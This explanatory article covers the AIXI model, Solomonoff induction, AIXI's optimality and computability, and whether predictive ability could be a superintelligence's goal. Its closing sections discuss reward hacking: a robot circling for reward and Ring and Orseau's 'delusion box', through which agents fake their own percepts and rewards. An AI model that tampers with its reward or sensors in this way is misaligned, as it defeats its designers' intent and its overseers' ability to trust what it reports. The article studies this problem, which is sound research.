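# AIXI and predictive ability as a goal for superintelligent agents

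## What is AIXI?

AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that acts as well as possible in a world it knows nothing about beforehand. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. Its predictive part considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express, and its decision rule picks the action with the highest expected reward according to those predictions. The name comes from the Greek letter ξ (xi), Hutter's symbol for the predictive part. No computer can run AIXI, but it gives people a definition to compare real or imagined agents against.

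Exact definitions matter to anyone who wants to give a goal to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Human happiness, for instance, has no definition precise enough for a machine. In 2014 the physicist Max Tegmark listed "the ability of the AI to predict the future", in the spirit of AIXI, among the few goals that seem rigorously definable. Whether predictive ability could serve as a superintelligent agent's goal, and whether AIXI shows how, depends on what AIXI maximises. Its equation shows this once the terms are defined.

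Ray Solomonoff published the predictive part of AIXI in 1964. Sterkenburg notes in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) that Solomonoff's 1964 presentation was not fully rigorous. Leonid Levin supplied exact foundations around 1970, and in 1978 Solomonoff proved that the predictions converge to the truth in any world with computable rules. Hutter added actions in 2000 and developed the theory in his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005). He published a new textbook with David Quarel and Elliot Catt in 2024.

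### Actions, percepts and rewards

At each step in the model, the agent outputs an action and the environment then returns a percept. AIXI's percepts consist of an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. The history is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far, and a policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) models the agent and its environment as computer programs. The agent's program reads percepts and writes actions, the environment's program reads actions and writes percepts, and neither can access the other's working memory. The set-up is symmetrical except that only the environment gives reward. Hutter's reason is that humans will eventually be the environment and want to decide what counts as good.

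The agent has to maximise the sum of its future rewards, not just the next one. Hutter's example is a series of chess games with a reward of 1 for each win and 0 at all other times. An agent that looked only one move ahead would assign nearly all moves the same value, zero, and would play very badly. The agent's horizon is how far ahead it counts rewards, and with what weights. In the simplest version of AIXI, the agent lives for a fixed number of steps, m, and every step up to m counts the same. A forecaster that only observes a sequence can treat each guess separately without doing worse, because its guesses do not affect what comes next.

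An agent that knew its environment and had unlimited computing power could choose its actions by exhaustive search. There are finitely many ways to behave over m steps, so the agent could calculate the result of each and pick the best. Exhaustive search would be enough to play perfect chess, but not to drive a car, because nobody can write down the program that the car's surroundings follow.

### Programs as hypotheses

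AIXI treats every program as a hypothesis about its unknown environment. A program remains a candidate if and only if, given the actions the agent has taken so far, it prints exactly the percepts the agent has received. At every stage, infinitely many programs pass this test, and they make different predictions about the future, so the agent needs to weight them.

A program of ℓ bits gets the weight $2^{-\ell}$, so each additional bit halves the weight. This is also the chance of producing the program by tossing a coin for each bit. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million ones has low complexity because "print a million ones" is a short instruction. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Program lengths depend on a reference machine, a universal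 computer chosen in advance, but changing the machine changes K by at most a constant.

Prediction with such a mixture of programs is Solomonoff induction. In the plain case, without actions, the probability that a sequence begins with the string x is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where U is the reference machine and the sum runs over minimal programs, those without idle bits at the end. To predict the next symbol, one divides: the probability of a after x is $M(xa)/M(x)$. These starting weights are the universal prior. Two old maxims meet in it, Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the facts and Ockham's preference for the simple ones.

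To see why this works, suppose that a 20-bit program prints the true sequence. The program is never ruled out, so M never falls below $2^{-20}$ along that sequence, however long it gets. M shrinks by at least half each time the predictor gives the actual next symbol a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most 20 times. The same reasoning shows that the total squared error for this sequence cannot exceed about 7.

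Chance does not spoil the result. Let μ be the true probabilities, with any computable rule behind them, and let the sequence consist of zeros and ones. Hutter states Solomonoff's theorem as

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}\left[\left(M(0\mid x_{<t})-\mu(0\mid x_{<t})\right)^2\right] \le \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2\cdot K(\mu)$$

up to an additive constant. Here $x_{<t}$ stands for everything seen before step t, and **E** for the average over sequences that μ generates. The left side adds up errors over all time and the right side is a finite number, so the errors must die away. The count of plain mistakes behaves well too. If a forecaster who knows μ makes E mistakes, Solomonoff induction makes at most E plus a term of the order of √E, as Leike and Hutter (2015) report in *On the Computability of AIXI*.

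Sterkenburg derives a version that needs no assumption about where the data come from. It uses log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. On any sequence, the total log loss of a mixture exceeds that of any member by at most minus the logarithm of that member's starting weight. The total loss of a member with weight $2^{-20}$ can therefore be at most 20 bits lower than the mixture's, however long the sequence. This holds because the mixture is a weighted sum that includes the member, so it gives any sequence at least the member's probability times its weight.

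Sterkenburg uses this to argue against the common claim that the theory proves Ockham's razor right. The guarantee requires only that every hypothesis has some positive weight, so any other assignment of positive weights would yield the same kind of bound with different constants. This seems correct, and it means that the role of simplicity in the model is to determine which worlds the predictor learns quickly.

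M has one oddity that comes back later. Some programs print a few symbols and then run for ever without printing another. Imagine that just two programs print a 1 first: a 2-bit program that continues with zeros, and a 3-bit program that falls silent. Then M(1) is 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8, but M(10) and M(11) together come to only 1/4. The missing eighth belongs to no continuation. A probability assignment of this kind is a semimeasure. Formally, it is a function ν on finite strings with $\nu(\text{empty string}) \le 1$ and

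$$\nu(x) \ge \sum_a \nu(xa)$$

for every string x. If both hold with equality throughout, ν is an ordinary probability measure.

The silent programs can't simply be thrown out, because no algorithm can identify them all. The theory needs a class of hypotheses that an algorithm can list. This rules out using just the computable measures, but the larger class of semimeasures, which allows for silence, can be listed. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) mention that the missing probability can be read as the chance that the environment ends or the agent dies, but they regard semimeasures as mainly a technical trick.

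### The equation

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, puts the whole agent in one line. At step k, AIXI takes the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\left[r_k+\cdots+r_m\right]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards, and q stands for a program that might be the environment. The line is easiest to read from right to left.

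The last sum is Solomonoff induction with actions added. It adds up the weights of all programs that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, print exactly the percepts $o_1r_1$ to $o_mr_m$. AIXI has already observed some of these percepts, and a program that gets any of those wrong contributes nothing. AIXI learns only by excluding such programs. It doesn't need separate hypotheses for random environments, because a mixture of deterministic programs can reproduce any computable probabilities.

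The square bracket contains the total reward from now to the end of the agent's life, which the agent tries to maximize. The total for each possible future is multiplied by that future's weight.

The left part of the formula is a chain of alternating maxima and sums. The agent controls its actions, so each maximum picks the best one, but it doesn't control its percepts, so each sum averages over them. The two alternate because the agent sees the percept of step k before it chooses the action of step k + 1, so its plan can depend on what it sees. Game-playing programs search in much the same way, but they assume the opponent will make the reply that is worst for the program instead of averaging over replies. The arg max at the front returns the action itself instead of its value.

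The user of the formula has to choose the sets of possible actions and percepts, the reference machine and the lifetime, and the formula determines everything else.

### An example with three programs

Suppose there are only three programs to consider, of 3, 5 and 8 bits, and the agent has one more step to take, in which it can go left or right. At an earlier step, it received a percept that the 3-bit program did not print.

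| Program | Starting weight | Share now | Reward for "left" | Reward for "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | – | – |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 8/9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 8 bits | 1/256 | 1/9 | 0 | 1 |

That percept reduces the 3-bit program's share of the total weight from 78 per cent to zero. The other two programs now share all the weight, still in the ratio 8 to 1. "Left" has an expected reward of 8/9 × 0.5, or 0.444, and "right" has 8/9 × 0.4 + 1/9 × 1, or 0.467, so AIXI goes right.

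The 5-bit program is eight times as likely as its rival, and under it "left" is the better action. An agent that acted only on the most probable program would go left. AIXI instead considers every program that fits its observations so far, and weights the reward each one predicts for an action by that program's probability. Here, the choice of action makes a larger difference to the reward under the less likely program.

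One more bit in the longer program would reverse the agent's action, even if the agent had seen the same things. If that program had needed 9 bits instead of 8, the shares would be 16/17 and 1/17, and "left" would win by 0.471 to 0.435.

If the agent instead has two steps, with the same rewards on offer at each, the reward from any first action reveals which program is true, so the agent can choose the best second action with certainty. Its expected reward at the second step is 8/9 × 0.5 + 1/9 × 1, or 0.556, compared with 0.467 when it had to act without knowing the true program. The information is therefore worth 0.089 in expected reward, and the equation includes this value without an extra term for curiosity. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter, highlights this property. AIXI explores when it expects the knowledge to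 increase its total reward, and stops once it is sure enough of its environment.

### In what sense AIXI is optimal

Genewein and colleagues state that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI, averaged over all computable environments with each weighted by the universal prior. This is true by construction, since AIXI's equation maximises that average. It does not imply that AIXI does best, or even well, in any particular environment. The result is therefore narrower than the claim in Hutter's early papers that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible.

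In 2003 Hutter hoped to show that AIXI is universally optimal, but he stated this as a claim that still needed proof. He already knew that no guarantee as strong as the error bound for prediction could hold for an agent that acts. A forecaster can always recover from a bad guess, but an agent may be unable to recover from a bad action. For example, suppose that in one environment, going left at the first step brings a reward of 1 at every step from then on, while going right brings 0. In a second environment, the rewards are reversed. The agent gets only one try, so whichever way it goes, it loses all future reward in one of the two environments.

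Hutter therefore turned to a weaker property, Pareto optimality. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in all environments and strictly better in at least one. AIXI meets this standard, but Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that every policy does when the comparison covers all computable environments, even a policy of always pressing the same button. This class is so wide that, wherever two policies choose different actions, it contains, for each choice, an environment that rewards it. Leike and Hutter concluded that their results undermine all existing optimality claims for AIXI, including the claim about its average performance, since that average depends on the choice of reference machine.

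*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which extends the theory to several agents, grants that a bad prior can keep AIXI from ever acting well. It still treats AIXI as a theoretical gold standard because AIXI's hypothesis class is arguably the most general one. That is a good reason to study AIXI, though a weaker one than the phrase "most intelligent agent possible" suggests.

### Why no computer can run it

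The obstacle already arises in the predictive part. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the argument for it in 1963, before Solomonoff's paper, against Rudolf Carnap's attempt at a formal logic of induction. In the simple form that Sterkenburg gives, for any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence of zeros and ones by computing the predictor's probabilities at each step and then writing down the symbol to which it gave one half or less. A computer can carry out this recipe, so the sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. Therefore no computable predictor learns every computable sequence. Solomonoff induction does learn them all, so it cannot be computable.

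Incomputability comes in degrees. The mildest kind that matters here is limit computability. An algorithm can produce a series of answers that approach the right one, but no one can tell how close they are at any point. Solomonoff's predictions are limit computable. In 2012 Hutter described AIXI's actions as limit computable too, for an agent with a finite lifetime. In 2015 Leike and Hutter found that AIXI is not limit computable with an infinite horizon and the original definition of value.

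They trace the difficulty to two sources. When two actions have exactly equal value, better and better approximations of those values may never reveal the tie, so the agent's choice may never settle. The original definition of value for an infinite life also counts only futures in which the percepts never stop, a condition that no finite amount of computation can check. Accepting any action whose value is within some small ε of the best solves the first problem, and defining value step by step solves the second. The resulting agent is limit computable.

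This may not help much in practice, because anyone who uses a limit-computable method has to stop at some point and accept the provisional answer. Sterkenburg argues that if a computable rule determines when to stop, the rule and the method together are an ordinary computable predictor, which Putnam's construction defeats. The universal guarantee therefore applies only to the limit, not to any predictor that someone could use.

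Weaker versions of AIXI exist. Hutter devised AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t units of time, and showed that it is at least as good as any other agent within those limits. It needs computing time of the order of $t\cdot 2^l$, and the factor $2^l$ is about $10^{30}$ for programs of just 100 bits. A more practical version, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces the class of all programs with a far smaller one and samples possible futures instead of searching them all. It learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and Pac-Man by trial and error, without being given the rules, and in 2012 Hutter considered this a practical breakthrough. Genewein and colleagues concede that modern progress in AI owes little to the theory behind AIXI, and that algorithms which both follow from the theory and scale remain elusive. They also point out that AIXI is incomputable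 but its hypotheses are all computable, so none of them contains AIXI itself, and more computing power would not fix this.

### Other goals for the same agent

Nothing in the machinery requires that the agent should want reward. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau rewrote the model with the goal as a replaceable part. An agent, in Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, consists of a utility function u, which assigns a value to each history; a horizon function w, which says how much the utility at each future step counts; and a prior ρ over environments. The value of a history h at time t is then

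$$v_t(h) = w(t,|h|)\,u(h) + \max_{a}\sum_{e}\rho(e\mid ha)\,v_t(hae)$$

where |h| is the length of the history, a an action and e a percept. The agent scores the history as it stands, adds the value of the best next action, and applies the same formula to everything that might follow. With the latest reward for u and the universal prior for ρ, this is AIXI. Ring and Orseau consider three alternatives.

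| Agent | Utility of a history | Steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising (AIXI) | the latest reward | all steps up to a fixed distance, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when the percepts first meet a set goal, otherwise 0 | all, with half the weight for each step of delay |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted its latest percept correctly, otherwise 0 | as for AIXI |
| Knowledge-seeking | higher, the less probable the prior made the history | only the step at a fixed distance |

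All four agents predict, and they can use the same ρ to do so. Only the prediction-seeking agent includes success at prediction in u, the quantity the agent tries to maximize.

Allowing any choice of u raises again the problem of programs that stop producing percepts. In AIXI, a future in which the percepts stop adds no more reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, such a future is as bad as the worst possible treatment, but subtracting 1 from every reward, so that they run from −1 to 0, makes it as good as the best. Leike and Hutter point out that this shift doesn't change which policy is optimal under an ordinary probability measure. Under a semimeasure, however, it can turn an agent that avoids the end of its percepts into one that seeks it. A utility function over histories therefore has to assign a value to histories that break off. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*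 (2025) addresses this problem, starting from the interpretation of the missing probability as a chance of death. It says that Orseau's template hints at a wide class of utility functions without developing it rigorously, and it defines optimal policies for a general class that includes the earlier proposals.

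## Does AIXI maximise predictive ability?

AIXI maximises reward, not predictive ability. It predicts only because good predictions help it choose actions that bring reward. Tegmark's 2014 list proposes predictive ability as a goal in its own right. Because the list mentions AIXI, a reader could easily conclude that AIXI already has that goal.

### Tegmark's search for a definable goal

In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, Tegmark (2014) discusses the hope that people could design a superintelligence that protects humanity and keeps this goal as it improves itself. He doubts that a "final goal" makes sense for such a machine. A chess program or a self-driving car can have one because its task has a known setting and end. A superintelligence might shape the whole future of life in the universe, so a truly well-defined goal would have to specify how all the particles in the universe should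 be arranged at the end of time. It is not clear that physics has an end of time, and if the particles reached that arrangement earlier, it would typically not last.

It is also unclear which arrangement to ask for. We could score every arrangement for goodness, but there are more than a googolplex of them. Most contain no stars, planets or people, and we can't use human preferences to score those. Tegmark traces words such as "good", "happy" and "meaningful" to preferences that evolution gave to one species, so they may not have a rigorous definition.

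A goal can also stop making sense as the agent learns more. Tegmark imagines an AI with the goal of maximising the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It first encourages compassion and church attendance. Then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of human beings and discovers that there are no souls, so its goal refers to nothing.

Tegmark therefore turns to quantities that physics could define. His first example is entropy, which a closed system increases without any help. Without gravity, this ends in a universe where everything is uniform and nothing changes, so hardly anyone would want an AI to aim for it. He then lists five more:

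- the fraction of the universe's matter that has the form of a particular organism, such as humans or *E. coli*
- "causal entropy", a stand-in for how many opportunities the future holds
- the ability of the AI to predict the future, in the spirit of AIXI
- the computational capacity of the universe
- the amount of consciousness in the universe, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi has linked to a quantity called integrated information

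Tegmark says that these goals seem likely to be definable in terms of particles, a claim that is harder to defend when the agent is also made of particles. He does not claim that any of them is desirable. Consciousness comes closest to being desirable, because on most definitions a universe without it has no meaning. But an agent that maximised consciousness might prefer ten billion people in unbearable suffering to nine billion happy ones. Tegmark makes no separate objection to predictive ability, though he fears that an AI with any such goal could pursue it better without humans.

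Tegmark's one-line entry on prediction cites Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). He does not explain how to measure predictive ability, or whether the agent should forecast whatever happens or may also cause events that are easy to forecast. AIXI does not resolve this question because it has a different goal.

### Prediction as a means to reward

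*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) describes four steps from data to behaviour. Induction finds models that fit past observations, and prediction uses them to forecast. Decision compares the forecasts for different options, and action carries out the choice. For example, we want to know whether it will rain because we have to decide whether to take an umbrella. AIXI's equation combines all four steps, but it maximises reward and has no term for predictive accuracy.

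Maximising reward and maximising correct predictions can require different choices, as an example with two buttons shows. Button A gives a reward of 1 and shows 20 random bits on a screen. Button B gives a reward of 0.9 and leaves the screen blank. Suppose the agent already knows all this, and a prediction counts as correct only if it gets the whole percept right.

| | Button A | Button B |
|---|---|---|
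| Reward per press | 1 | 0.9 |
| Chance of a correct prediction | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 |
| Total reward from 1,000 presses | 1,000 | 900 |
| Expected correct predictions in 1,000 presses | about 0.001 | 1,000 |

AIXI presses A every time. A prediction-seeking agent, which counts correct predictions, presses B, and it would do so even if B paid nothing.

Both agents can use the same mixture of programs, and both know that the 20 bits are as unpredictable as coin tosses. They differ in what they choose to look at. The agents tie if "the ability to predict the future" means having probabilities close to the true ones, but the agent that presses B does much better if it means how often an agent's forecasts come true.

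Reward also determines how much AIXI explores. In an example Hutter gave in 2003, an agent repeatedly chooses between two options. Each has a fixed cost of 1, 2, 3 or 4, all 16 combinations are equally likely, and the agent's goal is to keep costs down. It tries the first option, which costs 2. The second would cost 2.5 on average, so an agent that looks only one step ahead stays with the first for ever.

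An agent with a longer horizon, like AIXI, also considers how it could use what it learns. Trying the second option costs an extra 0.5 on average, but there is a one in four chance that it costs only 1, which would save 1 at every later step. The expected saving is 0.25 per step, so the trial is worth making if more than two steps remain after it. If the first option had cost 1, the agent would never try the second, whatever its horizon, because nothing can cost less than 1. It would never learn the second option's cost, but knowing it could not lower the agent's total cost.

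AIXI can remain ignorant in the same way. Its predictions converge to the truth for the actions it takes, but Hutter points out that this does not guarantee convergence for actions it doesn't take. AIXI may therefore hold wrong beliefs about an untried action forever. If those beliefs are too pessimistic, they can keep it from taking a better action.

Reward is also what counts in the standard measure of intelligence associated with AIXI. Shane Legg and Hutter started from the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to perform well in a large range of environments. In the notation of Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, the Legg-Hutter intelligence of a policy π at the start of its life is

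$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

where ν runs over the possible environments, w(ν) is the prior weight of each, and $V^{\pi}_{\nu}$ is the reward that π can expect there, with later rewards counting for less. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. In the two-button environment, a policy of always pressing A out of sheer habit scores as well as one that has worked out what the buttons do. Prediction raises the total score only indirectly, because the same habit would fail in many other environments.

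### When the two goals coincide

Maximising reward coincides with maximising predictive ability if the agent is rewarded for correct predictions and its actions cannot affect what it has to predict. Hutter calls an environment passive if the agent's output does not influence it. The weather is passive because it doesn't depend on whether anyone takes an umbrella, but a patient is not, because the wrong treatment can kill them.

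In 2003 Hutter worked through a passive case, in which the agent guesses a hidden sequence of zeros and ones. Its action at each step is to guess the next bit, and it receives a reward of 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. It needs no further observation, because the guess and the reward together reveal the bit.

Suppose first that the agent knows the true probabilities. It should then always guess the more probable bit. It will learn the same bit whatever it guesses, so it doesn't need to plan ahead or explore. Over m steps, its expected total reward is m minus its expected number of errors, so maximising expected reward means maximising the expected number of correct predictions.

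AIXI has to start without the true probabilities. We can't assume it will do exactly what Solomonoff induction would do, and Hutter warned in the paper that Tegmark cites that "things are not that simple". AIXI's hypotheses are programs that turn guesses into rewards, and many of these involve no hidden sequence. One program gives a reward of 1 for every guess, another never gives a reward, and a third rewards the agent whenever it repeats its previous guess. AIXI therefore has to learn that it faces a prediction task, as well as learn the sequence.

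This makes the guarantee much weaker. When a 20-bit program prints the sequence, Solomonoff induction makes at most 20 wrong guesses, because each error at least halves the total weight of the remaining programs.

For AIXI, an error may remove far less weight, because the chances of a reward for guessing 0 and for guessing 1 need not add up to one. If most of the weight belongs to programs that give no reward for either guess, the chances might be 2 per cent and 1 per cent. AIXI then guesses 0, and if it is wrong, it eliminates only the programs that reward guessing 0, which hold 2 per cent of the weight.

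We can still limit the number of errors. One of AIXI's hypotheses pays for correct guesses at the true sequence, and its weight is $2^{-20}$, give or take a constant factor. AIXI makes a wrong guess only if the programs that would pay for that guess weigh at least as much. Each error eliminates those programs, and the total weight of all programs is at most 1, so AIXI can make roughly $2^{20}$ errors at most, or about a million. Hutter's general bound is

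$$E \le c\cdot 2^{K(z)}$$

where E is the number of errors over all time, K(z) is the complexity of the sequence and c is a constant. For Solomonoff induction, the bound is proportional to K(z) itself.

Hutter proved this only for deterministic computable sequences and an agent that looks one step ahead. That horizon is long enough for guessing bits, but AIXI is supposed to use the same horizon for every task, and Hutter left the general case open. He also suspected that a much tighter bound exists, though he admitted that his arguments were weak. He could not construct a sequence on which AIXI makes more errors than some fixed multiple of K(z). In 2012 Hutter still found it curious that there were "only weak and limited rigorous results" about AIXI as a predictor.

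Outside prediction, a bound of this size can be the best possible. For example, a lock might have about a million codes, only one of which brings a reward. Each code takes only 20 bits to write down, but whatever order an agent tries them in, the right one may come last. Each wrong code rules out only itself, whereas an agent predicting a bit learns the right answer even when it guesses wrong. Hutter gave a similar example in 2003.

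Solomonoff induction therefore gives a better guarantee than AIXI for forecasting a passive sequence, even if AIXI is rewarded only for its forecasts.

### Agents that predict instead of plan

AIXI predicts its environment but not its own future actions, which it works out by searching through all the possibilities. Two later agents replace most of this search with prediction.

Catt and colleagues call theirs Self-AIXI. They took the idea from game-playing programs such as MuZero, which search for good moves and also train themselves to predict the moves that the search will recommend. Self-AIXI has a mixture of policies in addition to AIXI's mixture of environments. It treats its own past actions as data and gives more weight to the policies that predicted them well. After a history h, it takes the action

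$$\arg\max_a \sum_{\pi}\omega(\pi\mid h)\sum_{\nu}w(\nu\mid h)\,Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h,a)$$

Here ω and w are the current weights of the policies and environments. $Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h,a)$ is the expected reward in environment ν if the agent takes action a now and follows policy π afterwards. The formula has a single maximum, whereas AIXI's has one for every future step.

Self-AIXI improves because it picks the best action under its forecast of its own behaviour. This action is at least as good as the behaviour it forecast. The action then becomes part of the history, so the agent learns to expect better actions of itself and revises its estimates for the next choice.

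The process could get stuck. Suppose that an agent can take a reward of 0.5 now or enter a room with two levers, one of which gives a reward of 1 and the other nothing. AIXI values the room at 1, because it knows that it would pull the correct lever. If Self-AIXI predicts that it would pull the correct lever with a probability of only 0.4, it values the room at 0.4 and stays outside. It would choose correctly once inside, but it never goes in to find this out. With a prediction of 0.6, it would go in, pull the correct lever and correct its prediction.

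To exclude such cases, Catt and colleagues assume, roughly, that actions the agent doesn't usually take don't lead to situations in which its predicted behaviour is much further from the best. They conjecture that Self-AIXI meets this condition except in some exotic cases. They also assume that the mixture of policies contains Self-AIXI's own policy. Under these two assumptions, they prove that Self-AIXI's expected reward approaches AIXI's, as measured by the mixture of environments. They also compared simple computable versions of the two agents in five environments. The Self-AIXI version did better in three and equally well in the other two.

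AIQI, the agent in Kim and Lee's *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), does not use a model of the environment. It predicts only its own return, the total of its rewards over a fixed number of future steps, with later rewards counting for less. It uses a mixture of predictors to predict the return that would follow each possible action, and it usually takes the action with the highest expected return. Occasionally it acts at random.

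Kim and Lee prove that, for any small ε, AIQI can be set up so that its expected return eventually stays within ε of the best possible in every environment of a given class. AIXI lacks this property because it is deterministic, and no deterministic policy has the property when ε is below 1/4. The proof requires a grain of truth, which here means that the mixture must contain the true odds of each return. This condition is hard to satisfy because those odds depend on how AIQI behaves, and its behaviour depends on the mixture. Kim and Lee satisfy it with a reflective oracle, a theoretical device. They also use their method to prove a similar result for Self-AIXI without the assumption about unusual actions.

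In the two-button example, AIQI never has to predict the 20 bits. It can perfectly forecast the return from either button, and it presses A because A's return is higher. So although AIQI relies almost entirely on prediction, its goal is still reward. Self-AIXI would also press A once its forecasts were good enough.

### Goertzel's doubt

In *Are Prediction and Reward Relevant to Superintelligences?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2012) questions whether prediction or reward has much to do with superintelligence. He accepts that both are closely tied to intelligence in people and animals, but objects to treating them as the essence of minds far above ours. Prediction presupposes a linear flow of time, which such minds might not experience, and the pursuit of reward might be a habit of early minds that live in material scarcity. He contrasts these early minds with the intelligent ocean in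 Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*.

Goertzel also quotes a comment by Matt Mahoney, who says that evolution, humanity and the internet already exceed the human brain in knowledge and computing power. Mahoney thinks that none of them, except perhaps evolution, behaves like an agent that learns from rewards, and that prediction does not explain the intelligence of any of them.

The point about time seems weak, because Solomonoff induction requires only that data arrive in some order, and a machine that acts on the physical world receives its inputs in order, however it experiences them. The point about scarcity takes reward too literally. In the theory, reward is just a number that ranks outcomes, and a mind with plenty of everything could still prefer some outcomes to others. But if reward can represent any preference, saying that a superintelligence maximises reward tells us very little about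 it.

Mahoney's examples are more useful, though his point about humanity is hard to follow, since humanity forecasts eclipses and hurricanes. The examples suggest that a system can have a great deal of knowledge and computing power without pursuing any single goal, which counts against the idea that every superintelligence must resemble AIXI. Goertzel himself describes both his thoughts and the link between Hutter's theory and real intelligence as speculative.

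None of this refutes Tegmark's suggestion, which concerns the goals people could define for a superintelligence. Goertzel asks which concepts would best describe one. Someone could build a machine whose goal is correct prediction, even if most equally powerful minds cared about something else.

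## What would an agent do if its goal were correct prediction?

An agent can make more correct predictions by forecasting better or by making its percepts easier to forecast. Ring and Orseau argue that an AIXI-like agent with this goal would choose easy percepts, and would cut itself off from the world if it found a way. Neuroscientists and philosophers have debated a similar problem with the theory that animals act to minimise surprise.

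### The prediction-seeking agent

The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 for each percept it predicts correctly and 0 for the rest. Its prediction is whichever percept is most probable under its prior ρ, given everything that has happened so far:

$$\hat e=\arg\max_{e}\rho(e\mid ha)$$

Here h is the history and a is the action the agent has just taken.

The formula fixes the forecast, so the agent can't raise its score by forecasting dishonestly. It chooses only its actions, but these affect which percepts it gets. It can therefore raise its score by acting to get percepts that are easier to forecast, such as a blank screen instead of 20 random bits.

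Ring and Orseau also define an ideal version of each agent, which knows its true environment when it plans. The ideal prediction-seeking agent must still forecast with ρ, as if it did not know the environment. Otherwise, in a deterministic world, all its forecasts would be correct whatever it did, and the goal would give it no reason to prefer one action to another. The agent uses its knowledge of the environment to choose actions whose results ρ will predict correctly.

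### The delusion box

Goals often have shortcuts that their designers did not intend. Ring and Orseau mention a robot whose designers want it to explore, so they reward it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles. The robot soon learns that no behavior earns more reward than turning in circles. A powerful agent in the real world could probably take a more general shortcut by altering its own sensors or the wires that lead from them. Ring and Orseau model this with a delusion box, any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its percepts before it receives them.

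Imagine a small computer between a robot's camera and the rest of the robot. At each step, the robot outputs an action with two parts, an ordinary movement and a program d for the small computer. The world responds to the movement, and the camera produces a percept e′. The small computer then runs d on this percept, and the robot receives the result:

$$e=d(e')$$

At the start, d leaves every percept unchanged. The robot can replace it with any other program, such as one that ignores the camera and always shows a blue sky. The outside world cannot access d. The agent does not know at first that its actions have two parts, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to give the existence of a box a high enough probability for their arguments.

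They then consider whether each of their four agents would use the box. Where they cannot offer theorems and proofs, they give "statements" and "arguments" instead, so these results are less secure than the error bounds for Solomonoff induction.

The reward-maximising agent receives its reward as part of its percept, so it can program the box to show the highest possible reward, 1, at every step. Let p be the probability it gives to the existence of a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if a box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box brings 1 per step if the box exists and at worst 0 if it doesn't, so it is worth at least p. Leaving the box alone brings r̄ if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't. The agent will therefore use the box once

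$$p>p\,\bar r+(1-p),\quad\text{which is the same as}\quad p>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 switches when it is 67 per cent sure the box exists, and one that expects 0.9 switches at 91 per cent. These thresholds are upper limits, because the calculation assumes that the agent loses everything if it tries the box and no box exists. If the agent can send a program to the box and carry on with its ordinary work in the same step, it would switch at a much lower probability.

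Ring and Orseau add that the Gödel machine would not prevent this. The Gödel machine is Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Using the box is useful by the agent's own measure, so requiring proof would not stop it.

For the goal-seeking agent, each step of delay halves the value of success. Suppose it needs 10 steps to reach the goal in the real world, but could fake success in the box with 3 percepts. Success is worth 1/1,024 in the real world and 1/8 in the box, so the agent will use the box even if it thinks there is less than a 1 per cent chance that the box exists.

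### Why the predictor uses the box

The prediction-seeking agent would program the box to produce something predictable, such as the same percept forever. It must first learn that the box exists, but it can do so long before it understands the rest of the world.

The reason is that each error halves the remaining weight, which also limits the errors of Solomonoff induction. Suppose all possible worlds with a delusion box have a combined weight of $2^{-10}$, while the true world alone has a weight of $2^{-1000}$. The agent needs roughly 10 errors to become convinced that it has a box, but it might make 1,000 before it learns all the rules of its world. Ring and Orseau argue that once worlds with a box hold more than half of the remaining weight, the agent will immediately use the box to block out the world, because percepts from the world might lead to more errors.

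Ring and Orseau compare expected utilities for the reward-maximising agent, but they do not derive the figure of one half this way. The same comparison works here if r̄ stands for the share of predictions that the agent gets right without the box. An agent that is right nine times out of ten might then wait until it is 91 per cent sure of the box. This only delays the switch, since they assume that the agent can become as sure of the box as it needs to be.

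The box may not prevent many errors. If a 1,000-bit program prints everything the agent would otherwise perceive, the agent can make at most 1,000 errors in its lifetime without the box. In a world with real chance events, the agent would keep making errors without the box, so the number the box prevents grows for as long as the agent lives. Even a small reduction in errors is enough to make the agent use the box, because it gets nothing from the world that could make up for a wrong prediction.

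Ring and Orseau compare using the box to human drug use. Unlike a drug user, the reward-maximising agent can fake its reward and leave the rest of its percept alone, so it still sees what is going on. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see, so they can no longer see what is going on.

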